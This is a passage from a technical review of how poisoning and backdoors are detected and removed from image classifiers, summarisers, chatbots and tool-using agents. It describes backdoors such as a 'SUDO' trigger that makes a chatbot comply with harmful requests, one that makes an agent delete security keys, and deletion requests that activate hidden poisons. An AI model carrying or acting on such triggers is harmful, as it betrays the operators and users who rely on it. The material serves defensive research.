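Each poisoned training example pairs a genuine document with a summary the attacker has altered. Thota and Nilizadeh tested four kinds of alteration: reversing the sentiment, inserting toxic language, changing a single fact, and skewing the description of a demographic group. The attack uses no trigger, so the trained model produces faulty summaries of ordinary documents. In one example, a poisoned model was given a report of an earthquake that killed at least 47 people and wrote a positive summary in which thousands of residents were enjoying a camping trip.

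The experiments used nine fine-tuned models. Four have a separate encoder and decoder (BART-Large, T5-Small, Pegasus-Large and FLAN-T5-Large), and five are decoder-only models of the kind behind chatbots (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B). The data came from two news collections (MultiNews and CNN/DailyMail), WikiSum, and three collections of scientific papers. The main results are averages over training sets of 5,000 to 30,000 examples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned.

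The detector works in three steps:

1. Estimate how strongly each training example influences the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents.
2. Keep the fifth of the examples with the most influence, whether it raises or lowers the loss.
3. Flag those that fail any of four checks, one for each kind of attack. The sentiment check, for example, flags a negative summary of a positive document.

With 10% of the data poisoned, precision was between 86% and 96%, depending on the model and the attack. Thota and Nilizadeh report a recall of 84% to 94%, but this cannot be the share of all poisons. The second step kept only the most influential fifth, which contained 71% to 86% of the poisons, and the later checks cannot recover the poisons it dropped. If the reported recall refers to the poisons that reached the third step, the detector found about 60% to 80% of all poisons.

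For the ascent, they used a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 16 examples and at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, they measured ROUGE-1 on 500 clean documents. This score, between 0 and 1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. If the score fell below 95% of its original value, they went back to the previous checkpoint.

The next table compares the methods when 10% of the data is poisoned, with results averaged over all models and datasets. Recovery is the share of poisoned cases in which the model no longer shows the attacker's behaviour on new documents.

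| Method | Recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100% | 0.000 | 18 min |
| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 min |
| SISA | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 min |
| Selective pruning | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 min |
| Gradient ascent with the TracIn detector | 68.0% | −0.012 | 35 min |
| Adversarial training | 59.0% | −0.013 | 25 min |

SISA, an exact method, trains a separate model on each of ten parts of the data. Selective pruning deletes the 5% of neurons that respond most to the flagged examples. This version of adversarial training limits how much any one example can change the model.

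Poisoning had also made the models copy more from the source document. Similarity between summary and source sentences rose from 0.59–0.71 to 0.77–0.90, and ascent lowered it to 0.62–0.74.

Retraining scored exactly 100% on all four attacks with no change in ROUGE-1, so Thota and Nilizadeh may have used it as the reference point instead of measuring it. Including the 14 minutes both methods need for computing influence scores, retraining took 32 minutes and ascent took 28. Ascent saves more time on the big decoder-only models, where it takes about 8 minutes and retraining takes several hours.

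### Why ascent did so little damage

High precision is part of the explanation. At 90% precision, the flagged set contains one clean summary for every nine poisons, so nearly all of the ascent in the summarisation experiments acted on poisons. By contrast, Δ-Influence flagged more than six clean images for every poison with the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10.

This precision comes mainly from the detector's third step. When 10% of the data is poisoned, the most influential fifth of the examples contains roughly 80% of the poisons, so removing that whole fifth would give a precision of only 40%. The checks in the third step raise precision to about 90%, but Thota and Nilizadeh designed them for the four attacks in the test. A developer facing an unknown attack would have to guess what to check for.

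The high poisoning rate also raises precision. At the same error rates, a precision of 90% on data that is 10% poisoned would fall to 45% if only 1% were poisoned.

Thota and Nilizadeh did not deliberately test low precision. The lowest average precision they report is 84.6%, for an attack that spreads the poisons evenly over high, medium and low influence to hide them from the detector. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8% under this attack, but recovery fell only from 90.5% to 89.2%. Their text gives lower recovery rates, 78% to 82% for attacks designed to evade the detector and 85.3% otherwise. Gradient ascent does not train on the missed poisons, which may be why missing them reduced recovery so little. Precision fell by less than five points, so this result provides almost no evidence about the effect of false positives.

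The comparison with TracIn comes closer to such a test, because it changes the detector but keeps the unlearning method the same. With TracIn, recovery was 17 points lower and the loss in ROUGE-1 was three times as large. More false positives would produce this pattern, but Thota and Nilizadeh don't report TracIn's precision, so the cause could also be more missed poisoned examples.

Precision cannot fully explain the damage that gradient ascent does. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave it a perfect flagged set for the Witches' Brew attack, and their image classifier still lost more than ten points of accuracy. The damage also depends on how far the ascent goes. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that ascent on genuine triggered examples removed backdoors from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but that continuing the ascent damaged the model. When the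 examples carried a reconstructed trigger instead, ascent often removed the backdoor, but the model lost much of its accuracy on clean images.

Early stopping prevents this kind of collapse in the summarisation models, so their small loss in ROUGE-1 is partly a result of the method. But the average loss was under 1%, far from the 5% that triggers early stopping, so in most runs the ascent probably ended at the 50-step limit instead. With batches of 16, 50 steps cover 800 examples, less than one pass through a typical flagged set of about 1,000.

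The details of the ascent are uncertain, though. Thota and Nilizadeh also estimate that it takes 50,000 updates, which would mean 50 passes. They describe the learning rate as a tenth of the one used for fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning rate they list is only twice the ascent rate. They did not vary the step limit, the learning rate or the stopping rule, so it is unclear which matters most.

With a less precise detector, early stopping might end the ascent before the attack is gone. The experiments therefore show that short, closely monitored ascent can work on text when about nine in ten flagged examples are poisons. This result is consistent with SCRUB's failures on image classifiers, where most flagged examples were clean.

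Some detector-based methods for language models don't use gradient ascent. *DUP* (2025) combines two detectors, then removes the backdoor by distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. It trains only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model.

### Recovering the trigger

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can make new training examples that pair it with correct answers, and then no longer needs the flagged examples for the unlearning itself. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) recovered the trigger by training the poisoned model to name it, an ability they call backdoor self-awareness.

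Suppose the word "SUDO" makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the poisoned data and on a reversed copy, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the request.
2. Show the model harmful requests without the trigger and ask it to propose a word or phrase that would make it comply.
3. Add each proposal to ten harmful requests, count how often the model from step 1 complies, and use reinforcement learning to make successful proposals more likely.
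4. Add the five best proposals to harmful requests, pair these with safe responses, and retrain on them together with the original data.

The reward in step 3 is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{attack}}\,(1 + R_{\text{length}})$$

where $R_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal works, and $R_{\text{length}}$ is close to 1 for short proposals and close to 0 for long ones. A short proposal that does not work earns nothing. The overlap between the proposed and the true trigger was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and between 0.54 and 1 afterwards.

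In step 4, the original data still contains all the poisons. The roughly 1,000 new examples directly contradict those poisons, which the clean images in the earlier backdoor experiments did not do.

Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. XSTest measures how well a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The ability scores for the vulnerable-code backdoor come from HumanEval, a programming test. The other ability scores come from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the results before and after unlearning.

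| Effect of the trigger | Attack success | Ability | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79.4% → 4.7% | 40.0% → 40.9% | 58.8% → 54.8% |
| The same, with harmless-looking poisons | 67.3% → 5.1% | 43.8% → 44.1% | 86.8% → 70.4% |
| Ignores the operator's restrictions | 85.4% → 4.9% | 38.8% → 38.9% | 69.6% → 59.2% |
| Produces gibberish | 100% → 4.5% | 39.7% → 39.3% | 88.4% → 88.8% |
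| Writes vulnerable code | 53.6% → 0% | 56.9% → 70.6% | – |

The models kept their general abilities, but two of them lost more than ten points on XSTest. Step 4 trains the model to refuse requests that contain the proposed triggers, and some of this refusal apparently spread to harmless requests. The three methods that Shen and colleagues compared with this one produced similar gains in programming, so the gain is not specific to this method.

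One of those methods used the same retraining with triggers found by GCG, a gradient-based search. These triggers were mostly wrong, and attack success after unlearning was between 36% and 100%. But the models' MMLU-Pro scores never fell by more than 0.2 points. A wrong trigger left the backdoor in place but did little damage to the model's knowledge, whereas gradient ascent can destroy a model if there are too many false positives.

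The developer must know what the attack does to score the proposals. The method also needs much more computation than older defences because it uses reinforcement learning.

### Training a model to ignore the trigger

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, estimate the trigger from a detector's output. They group texts by the model's internal representations, flag small, compact groups, and look for words or phrases that are unusually common in them. They then insert the suspected trigger into clean texts and train the model to treat both versions alike. If $p$ and $h$ are the model's output probabilities and internal representation for a clean text, and $p^t$ and $h^t$ those for the same text with the trigger, the method minimises

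$$L_{\text{clean}} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^t) + \mathrm{KL}(p^t\,\|\,p) + 0.1\,\bigl(1-\cos(h,h^t)\bigr) + 0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean texts, and the last keeps the weights close to those of the poisoned model.

Chapagain and colleagues developed this method because gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to another wrong class instead of disabling it. They therefore also measured accuracy on texts containing the trigger, which is essentially corrected accuracy.

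The experiments covered text classification only, with five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B before and after unlearning, on film reviews (SST-2) and on news articles with four possible topics (AG News):

| Dataset | Trigger | Poison success rate | Corrected accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 91.3% → 9.9% | 54.2% → 93.3% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
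| SST-2 | Fixed phrase | 99.1% → 9.0% | 50.4% → 92.0% | 96.2% → 94.2% |
| SST-2 | Sentence structure | 93.1% → 20.0% | 53.2% → 79.4% | 95.2% → 94.2% |
| AG News | Rare words | 84.8% → 9.3% | 36.2% → 90.4% | 89.7% → 90.6% |
| AG News | Fixed phrase | 95.1% → 9.2% | 28.7% → 91.0% | 90.2% → 90.8% |
| AG News | Sentence structure | 99.2% → 24.0% | 25.6% → 77.7% | 91.5% → 91.2% |

The sentence-structure attack rewrites the whole text in an unusual form, which makes it harder to classify. Even models trained only on clean data reached a corrected accuracy of just 79% on both datasets, so part of the "poison success" that remains after unlearning is ordinary error. The worst result was for Mistral 7B on AG News, where corrected accuracy was 46.8% after unlearning, compared with 78.5% for the clean model.

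The method did not always beat ascent-like algorithms. Against the rare-word attack on SST-2, NPO gave LLaMA-2 a corrected accuracy of 95.0%, slightly above the 93.3% in the table. But against the sentence-structure attack, NPO averaged only 66.9%, and its results varied widely between runs.

False positives should harm this method less than they harm gradient ascent, because it never pushes the model away from the label of a flagged text. A few clean texts in the flagged set hardly change which words are unusually common. If there are many, though, the estimated trigger could be an ordinary word such as "excellent", and training a sentiment classifier to ignore that word would make it less accurate. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure the detector's precision or recall, and they leave varying its quality to future work.

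### Agents with an unknown trigger

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence for developers who download a finished model and may not have the training data or know the trigger. The developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. This defence doesn't flag any training examples as poisoned, so it can't produce false positives.

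One study tested Qwen3-8B as an agent that uses software tools for everyday, office and banking tasks. One of the backdoors made the agent delete a directory of security keys whenever its instructions said that the user was in Reykjavik. Installing a second backdoor erased the original in 56 of 100 cases. The original attack survived largely intact in 15 cases and partly in 10. In the other 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original attack, and in 8 of these the trigger mostly set off the second backdoor's action.

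The next stage removed most of the attack's remaining effect. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when Huang and colleagues trained the model simply to carry out the user's task despite the known trigger, and in 14 of 18 cases when they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious action.

In these experiments, the defence only slightly reduced utility, measured as the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed between 50% and 69% of these tasks, depending on the kind of task. The averages stayed in this range after the attack and after the defence. Training on the user's task lowered utility by about four percentage points.

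These averages include some large losses. Of the seven backdoors tested at several learning rates, two left an agent that completed only 0% to 4% of its tasks at the default rate, while lower and higher rates preserved much more of its utility. These losses came from installing a backdoor, which is also the first of the defence's two stages, so a developer would have to check utility after each one. All the results come from a single model.

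*BackFlush* (2026) proposes a related defence that trains a language model on auxiliary data and then unlearns that data. To unlearn it, *BackFlush* rotates the model's internal representations of words instead of using gradient ascent, which it argues damages weights indiscriminately.

### Damaged text in the flagged set

*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* tested three kinds of damage to correctly flagged text: random masking of words, rewriting by a language model, and watermarks, statistical patterns that some models leave in the text they write.

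The main experiments used an algorithm called RMU to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of flagged text towards a random vector while keeping those of retained text close to the original model's. The table gives accuracy on questions about the hazardous knowledge, where lower is better and chance is 25%, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

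| Flagged text | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original text | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of words masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Watermarked (KGW method) | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Watermarked (SynthID method) | 32.2% | 56.8% |

The damage made almost no difference. The models also failed on nearly the same questions, and the failures with each damaged version overlapped by more than 93% with those for the original text. Unlearning became less effective when more than 30% of the words were masked, or when the watermark was strong enough to garble the text.

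The one larger effect on utility came in a second experiment, in which NPO removed the text of the Harry Potter books from another model. The model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 66.9 to 57.2 when NPO used the original text, and to 50.7 when it used the rewritten version.

Unlearning is probably robust to this damage because the damaged text still contains the important words. Rewriting preserved 94.5% of the important words in one sample passage, and unlearning on those words alone worked about as well as using the full text. A masked passage about a virus is still about the virus, so the update still acts on the knowledge the developer wants to remove. A false positive, by contrast, is an intact text that the model should keep learning from, so removing its effect damages something useful. Robustness to masking and rewriting is therefore no reason to expect robustness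 to false positives.

In a backdoor test, *RapidUn* (2025) uses an incomplete flagged set, giving its algorithm only about 40 of the 799 poisoned texts.

| Error | Study | Largest error tested |
|---|---|---|
| Missed poisons | *RapidUn* | About 95% of the poisons missed |
| Clean training examples flagged as poisons | Thota and Nilizadeh | About 15% of the flagged set |
| Facts outside the training data | Kim and colleagues | 91% of the flagged facts |
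| Right text, damaged wording | *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* | 90% of the words masked |

None of these experiments used a flagged set with more clean training examples than poisons, although most of the image experiments with real detectors did. This case could be tested in Thota and Nilizadeh's set-up with little extra work, by running the same ascent on the most influential fifth of the data without the four checks. The precision of that flagged set would be about 40%.

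## What poison success rate and test accuracy do not show

Most of the experiments so far used poison success rate and test accuracy to evaluate unlearned models. A model can do well on both and still misclassify nearly every triggered image. The table gives results for four invented models, each with ten classes. The attacker wants the trigger to make the model answer "airplane", and the triggered test images come from the other nine classes.

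| Invented model | Poison success rate | Test accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor intact | 98% | 92% | 2% |
| Always answers "cat" | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Answers "frog" for most triggered images | 2% | 91% | 15% |
| Repaired | 1% | 91% | 90% |

Test accuracy barely distinguishes the model with the intact backdoor from the repaired model. The model that always answers "cat" has the best poison success rate of the four, and the broken SCRUB models in Li and colleagues' experiments passed the 5% test in the same way. Using both measures reveals the failures of these first two models, but not of the third, where the trigger still controls the answer but produces a different one. Corrected accuracy distinguishes this third model from the repaired one.

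SalUn, an unlearning algorithm, could produce a model like the third one. It changes only the weights with the largest gradients on the flagged examples, and trains the model to give those examples random labels. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues tested a simplified version that picks the random label from the nine classes other than the attacker's. A poisoned example that truly belongs to one of those nine classes gets a wrong label eight times out of nine.

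SalUn lowered the poison success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 0.0% and 1.4%, but it may have redirected the trigger to other wrong classes instead of disabling it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not report corrected accuracy, which would distinguish the two. In the BadNets test, a clean model mistakes about 1.1% of the patched images for the attacker's class through ordinary error, but after SalUn the figure was 0.1%, which suggests that the patch now steers the model away from that class.

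### Choosing settings without an attacked test set

Researchers can compute all three measures because they planted the attack themselves. A developer usually has no attacked test set and no data that is certain to be clean, so they must choose an algorithm's settings using proxies. If the trigger is a visible patch, the developer can copy it onto ordinary images. A faint pattern is harder to copy, and Witches' Brew has no trigger.

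Choosing settings by accuracy on held-out data favours the backdoor if those images also contain poisons, just as choosing by accuracy on the retained set does. Suppose that 1% of the held-out images are poisons, and that a model with the backdoor intact and a repaired model both classify 92% of the clean images correctly. Accuracy is then about 92.1% for the backdoored model and 91.1% for the repaired one, because only the backdoored model matches the poisons' false labels. A developer who picks the settings with the highest accuracy would therefore keep the backdoor.

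The flagged poisons offer another stand-in, since a repaired model should stop giving them the attacker's label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined the two:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy on clean held-out images} - \text{share of known poisons given the attacker's label}$$

In their main experiments the developer knew 45 poisons, so each poison moved the score by 2.2 points. They used the score to decide which of two layers to edit with an algorithm described below. On a ResNet-18, this led them to the better layer in 29 of 30 tests with two of the triggers. But on VGG-16, another image network, it led them to the worse layer in all three runs with one trigger. The poison success rate there was 8.8%, while the other layer would have given 0.7%. False positives would distort this score just as they distort PTN's stopping rule.

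Settings that suit one attack may also fail on another. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose SSD's settings on BadNets with every poisoned example flagged, then reused them for three other triggers. SSD lowered the poison success rate for those three to at most 0.6%, but its test accuracy, averaged over all the digit experiments, was 41.6%, compared with 98.2% for retraining.

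### Why outputs cannot prove removal

Even a model that answers every triggered image correctly may still contain what it learned from the poisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a model's outputs can rule this out. Take any model $g$ that behaves well, such as one retrained without the poisons, and write its output as $V h_g(x) + b$, where $h_g(x)$ is its last hidden layer. Then add the last hidden layer $h_f(x)$ of the poisoned model, with zero weights on its connections to the output:

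$$\tilde g(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_g(x) \\ h_f(x) \end{bmatrix} + b$$

The combined model gives the same outputs as $g$ on every input, so its accuracy, poison success rate and any other score computed from outputs are the same. But its hidden layer contains all the information about the trigger that was in the poisoned model.

This shows that such a model can exist if the network has room for the extra features, but not that unlearning algorithms produce one. The hidden copy is also harmless as long as nobody changes the weights, because the model behaves exactly like $g$ even on triggered images.

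Researchers use probes to find out what real algorithms leave behind. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network to measure what information a layer contains. It is hard to know what result to expect from a model that has truly forgotten.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget whole classes. On CIFAR-10, most of the algorithms brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero or nearly zero, but a probe on the last hidden layer still recognised between 62% and 93% of its images. They conclude that the algorithms mostly disconnect the features from the output. However, a probe on a model retrained without that class recognised 77%, because features learned from the other nine classes also help with the tenth. SCRUB's figure was 75%, so on this measure it retained no more than retraining would. Only the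 higher values, such as SalUn's 93%, point to information left over from training on the forgotten class.

An unlearned model can also differ from a retrained one without retaining a trace of the removed data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared models' internal features with those of ten retrained models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For the forgotten class, another retrained model scored 0.80, the original model 0.58, SSD 0.60 and SCRUB 0.52, although SSD and SCRUB both had 0% accuracy on that class. The drop from 0.58 to 0.52 means SCRUB made the features less like a retrained model's, which could be due to damage as easily as to remaining memory of the class.

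### Editing one layer

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested a backdoor, using an algorithm whose effect on one layer they could calculate. They call it a projection edit. At the chosen layer, each image produces a vector of activations $x$. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors over the retained images. The edit works in three steps:

1. Rescale the activations to $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, so that retained images vary equally in every direction.
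2. Find the $k$ directions in which the flagged images lie farthest from the retained average, measured by their mean squared distance.
3. Delete these directions, which gives the new activations

$$x' = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} Q\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

where $Q$ sets the $k$ directions to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This is a fixed linear operation, so the developer can build it into the network without any training. In the traffic-sign example, patched signs of every kind would share a strong activation that ordinary signs lack. The edit deletes it, and the octagon decides the answer.

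In theory, a linear probe trained to tell flagged images from retained ones at the edited layer can explain at most a share $t/(1+t)$ of the variance, where $t = \pi\lVert Q\delta\rVert^2$. Here $\pi$ is the share of flagged images among those probed, and $\delta$ is the rescaled difference between the two groups' averages. The limit does not hold for the version used in the backdoor experiments, which includes a small correction for numerical stability. It also does not cover the layers before the edited one, which remain exactly as the attack left them.

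Testing the edit on the known poisons can also mislead about how it affects new images with the trigger. If $k$ is at least the number of flagged images, the edit gives every flagged image exactly the average activations of the retained images. All the flagged images may then lose the attacker's label, whether or not a new image with the trigger does.

### The attack on CIFAR-10 before and after the edit

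The experiments trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 450 of which were poisons. The developer had flagged 45 of the poisons and no clean images. Besides BadNets, the experiments used two triggers that affect the whole image. Blended mixes in a fixed noise image at 20% strength, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. The table gives poison success rates averaged over five runs. The results for the edit are from the layer the score selected, which was the last hidden layer for Blended and a middle layer for the other two triggers.

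| Algorithm | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 94.6% | 99.9% | 77.1% |
| Retraining | 94.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.5% | 99.9% | 77.4% |
| Projection edit | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| SalUn | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The edit lowered test accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, while SalUn lowered it by about one point. The edit was less reliable when there were more poisons. With 5% of the data poisoned, the Blended attack still succeeded 44.5% of the time after the edit.

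SalUn succeeded even though it also trains on the missed poisons with their false labels. Each of its batches combined 64 flagged poisons with 128 retained images, and on average only about one of those 128 was a missed poison.

Provable forgetting did not stop the attack when most of the poisons were missed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a digit classifier that allows exact unlearning by subtraction, as Cao and Yang's method does. After the classifier unlearned the 10% of poisons that were flagged, the BadNets trigger still worked on 95.0% of the images, because the other 90% remained.

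### Finding the trigger inside the network

To look for the trigger in the CIFAR-10 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues froze the network and fitted a new last layer to all 45,000 training images, including the poisons with their false labels. With the features from just before the last-layer edit, the poison success rate was 94% for BadNets, 100% for Blended and 73% for WaNet. With the features SalUn left, it was 95%, 100% and 79%.

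The same test on a clean model, which had never trained on a poison, gave rates of 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%. The features of almost any image network apparently respond to Blended's noise pattern, so more than half of the Blended result can't be counted as evidence that a trace of the poison remains. For the other two triggers, the gap between the two models is wide. However, the new last layer learned the link to the attacker's class from the poisons, so the probe shows only that the features make the attack easy to relearn. A last layer fitted only to clean images might not bring the attack back.

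A relearning test measures this ease directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues continued training each model on batches of 120 clean images and 8 known poisons. The cells give the poison success rate after 0, 1, 5 and 10 steps.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 1 / 1 / 4 / 20% | 0 / 1 / 88 / 98% | 1 / 2 / 8 / 49% |
| Last-layer edit | 40 / 97 / 99 / 99% | 9 / 100 / 100 / 100% | 15 / 76 / 92 / 92% |
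| Middle-layer edit | 1 / 3 / 98 / 99% | 15 / 91 / 100 / 100% | 6 / 10 / 66 / 91% |
| SalUn | 0 / 1 / 87 / 91% | 0 / 0 / 50 / 88% | 2 / 2 / 6 / 38% |

After the last-layer edit, the attack returned in a single step. For BadNets, though, this edit had not hidden the attack well, since 40% of triggered images still got the attacker's label. The middle-layer edit hid it much better, but the attack still returned within five steps.

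A control is necessary because the clean model learned the Blended trigger from nothing to 88% in five steps. If an edited model recovered the trigger in five steps, that would be little evidence that it had kept it. The clean and edited models differ clearly after one step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also taught the edited models a new trigger of the same kind, which reached only 1% to 6% after one step, so the fast return is specific to the old trigger.

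Probes found the trigger in the SalUn model, but that model relearned Blended and WaNet more slowly than the clean model learned them. This may be because SalUn had trained the model to give triggered images other labels, which relearning first had to undo. If so, slow relearning does not prove that the trace is gone.

The test is also harsher than ordinary further training because poisons made up 6% of each batch, about seven times their share of the retained set. Training on the retained set might bring the attack back more slowly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test training on clean images alone.

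### Finding the remaining poisons and retraining

The directions that the edit deletes can also be used to detect poisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored every unflagged image by how far its activations extend along these directions, removed the highest-scoring images together with the 45 known poisons, and retrained. They used two cutoffs for removal. One is the top 675 images, which requires the developer to know roughly how many poisons there are. The other is a score that about 90% of the known poisons would exceed. Precision and recall refer to the 405 poisons that were still unknown.

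| Trigger | Rule | Images flagged | Precision | Recall | Poison success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Top 675 | 675 | 58.4% | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| BadNets | Threshold | 366 | 100% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Blended | Top 675 | 675 | 60.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blended | Threshold | 362 | 99.5% | 89.0% | 88.6% |
| WaNet | Top 675 | 675 | 40.7% | 67.8% | 17.1% |
| WaNet | Threshold | 2,060 | 17.9% | 90.0% | 3.0% |

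Each rule outperformed the edit on two of the three triggers. Test accuracy was about 92.7% to 92.9% in every row, even though the WaNet threshold removed about 1,700 clean images. The Blended threshold had nearly perfect precision, but it missed about 45 poisons, which were enough for the attack to still work. A similar number of missed BadNets poisons did no harm, so the number a developer can safely miss depends on the trigger.

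Retraining also did well on the relearning test when recall was high. After 100 steps, the models from the "top 675" rule had relearned BadNets to 23% and Blended to 90%, compared with 28% and 94% for the clean model and 95% and 100% for the last-layer edit. Retraining requires a full training run, which took only about three minutes for this small network.

### Slightly altered inputs

Testing the exact trigger can miss behaviour on inputs that are close to it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied this for ordinary images that a model should forget. For a deleted image $x$ with label $y$, they add small random changes to get versions $x'$ within a distance $\tau$, and compute

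$$r_\tau(x,y) = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model assigns } x' \text{ to } y]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model assigns } x' \text{ to } y]}$$

Hsu and colleagues use the term residual knowledge for cases where an unlearned model recognises altered versions of a deleted image more often than a retrained model does, so that the ratio of the two rates is above 1. On CIFAR-10, they found residual knowledge for more than 7% of the deleted images, using changes too small for a person to notice.

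Fine-tuning and CFk left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent and SSD gave values below 1 even on unaltered images. Hsu and colleagues consider such values more tolerable, which makes sense for privacy, but they indicate damage when the removed example is a false positive.

They also measured how many epochs of training on the deleted images each model needed to fit them again about as well as the original model had. A retrained model needed 17 epochs on average. The NegGrad+ model needed one, although its accuracy figures were among the closest to the retrained model's. The SCRUB model still did not fit the images that well after 30 epochs.

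The experiments included no poisons. For a poison, $y$ would be the attacker's label, and an $r_\tau$ above 1 would mean that slightly altered poisons still get that label too often. Computing $r_\tau$ requires a retrained model, which the developer was trying to avoid. Developers more urgently need to know whether altered triggers still work. While preparing their controls, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a noise image completely different from the trigger set off the Blended backdoor on 99.9% of images in the poisoned model, and on none in a clean one. A developer who has reconstructed a trigger should therefore test variations of it too.

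### Deletion requests that activate an attack

Unlearning can also activate a poisoning attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attack in which the training data contains both poisons and examples that cancel their effect, so the model passes its tests. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples, and the attack then works even if the developer retrains from scratch. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes a version in which the data to be deleted is clean, so inspecting the request does not reveal the attack. Developers should therefore retest a model after every deletion, including those made for privacy.

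### When hidden traces matter

If a developer will deploy the model unchanged and nobody else can alter its weights, only its behaviour matters, because a trace of the poison that never affects an output does not harm users. The tests then have to cover corrected accuracy and variations of the trigger, but they need not examine the network's internals.

Further training may restore a backdoor that unlearning appeared to remove. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warned that a backdoor can remain despite a low attack success rate, and that developers often fine-tune cleaned models for new tasks. The risk is greatest when the new data comes from the same source as the old and still contains undetected poisons, or when an attacker can add more. Releasing the weights also lets other people train the model on data that the developer never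 sees.

Later changes to a model may weaken a removal, even if they are unrelated to it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small language model, then erased two unrelated facts. The loss on the first fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when it was erased, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 as the other two were erased. The experiment involved no poisons, and the fact was still far from restored, but a test result from before the later edits would have been out of date.

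If a model will be modified later, searching for the remaining poisons and then retraining is safer than relying on an edit that has been checked only by testing the model's outputs. A developer who cannot do this can take a copy of the model and run a relearning test, which measures how quickly the attack returns with further training. The test needs a clean model of the same kind for comparison, because a fast return could otherwise mean only that the trigger is easy to learn.
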